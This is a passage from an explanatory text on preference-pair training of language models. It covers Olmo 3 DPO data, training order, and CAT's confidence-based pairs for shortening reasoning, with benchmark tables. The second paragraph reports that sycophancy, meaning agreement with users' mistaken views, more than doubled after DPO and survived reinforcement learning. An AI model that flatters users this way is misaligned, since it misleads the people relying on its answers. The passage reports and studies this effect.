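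The Olmo 3 pairs differ from the fresh samples that helped in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 DPO dataset with 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Such pairs can teach the model before reinforcement learning begins to sample from it.

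Preference pairs can also teach unwanted behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. The model's rate of sycophancy remained high after reinforcement learning, so a later stage with answer checks may not remove habits that the preference pairs introduced.

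The order of training can also matter. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on mathematics raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 58.7%, but then training on chat prompts lowered it to 33.3%. Training on chat first and mathematics second gave 54.7%, and mixing the two in one run gave 57.3%. All these runs used DPO, so the differences came from the data and their order.

### Preference pairs that shape the length of reasoning

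Preference pairs can also teach a model how long to reason, which an answer check does not measure. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, chose the shortest correct one and usually rejected the longest incorrect one. The dataset also included pairs in which the rejected solution was wrong and shorter than the chosen one, to avoid teaching the model to stop too early. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions mainly shortened the reasoning, whereas DPO on the pairs also improved accuracy.

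*CAT* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forms preference pairs from two correct solutions or two wrong ones. It labels the shorter solution as preferred when both are correct and the longer one when both are wrong. The rationale for the second rule is that the model should think more about problems it cannot yet solve.

CAT stands for confidence-adaptive thinking. It measures confidence by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the solution. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $n$ tokens in the solution, the measure is

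$$\mathrm{SC}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,\pi(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

Pairs of correct solutions and pairs of wrong solutions both receive a high priority if the shorter solution is also more confident. CAT prioritises these wrong pairs to discourage hasty but confident mistakes. Jiang and colleagues keep at most one pair of each kind per problem. They train with a version of SimPO, the loss without a reference model, in which each solution's weight also depends on its confidence and length.

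They sampled 20 solutions to each of 2,000 problems from the MATH training set and trained on two GPUs. The table compares CAT with DAST, the token-budget method from the previous section. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of tokens per response. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DAST | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 91.7 / 3,657 | 93.5 / 2,997 | 93.9 / 2,431 |
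| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3 / 12,831 | 56.7 / 10,804 | 58.9 / 9,880 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, GPQA | 49.2 / 8,553 | 52.0 / 8,068 | 54.0 / 7,781 |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 96.2 / 5,549 | 96.5 / 4,402 | 96.6 / 3,546 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 74.4 / 14,437 | 75.6 / 13,433 | 76.7 / 11,774 |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 59.9 / 7,241 | 59.9 / 6,380 | 60.9 / 4,819 |

CAT shortened the responses in every row without lowering accuracy. The reductions in length are more convincing than the gains in accuracy, some of which are very small. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 5.6 points is five more correct answers in 90 attempts, since the results average three runs on 30 problems. Another method, ConCISE, shortened this model's responses on MATH-500 further, to 2,187 tokens, but accuracy fell to 89.5%.

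An ablation on the same model suggests that the confidence-weighted loss contributed much of the reduction in response length on MATH-500. With CAT's pairs but without the confidence weights, responses averaged 2,869 tokens and accuracy was 93.6%. With the weighted loss but without CAT's method of selecting pairs, responses averaged 2,512 tokens and accuracy was 93.0%.

The cap of 4,096 tokens per training sample may also have influenced what the model learned. A trace that reaches the cap before giving an answer looks like a long wrong solution, even if the model would have solved the problem with more tokens. Unless the procedure removes such traces, it could label them as preferred over shorter wrong solutions. This would encourage longer reasoning on hard problems but would not teach the model to finish long solutions correctly.
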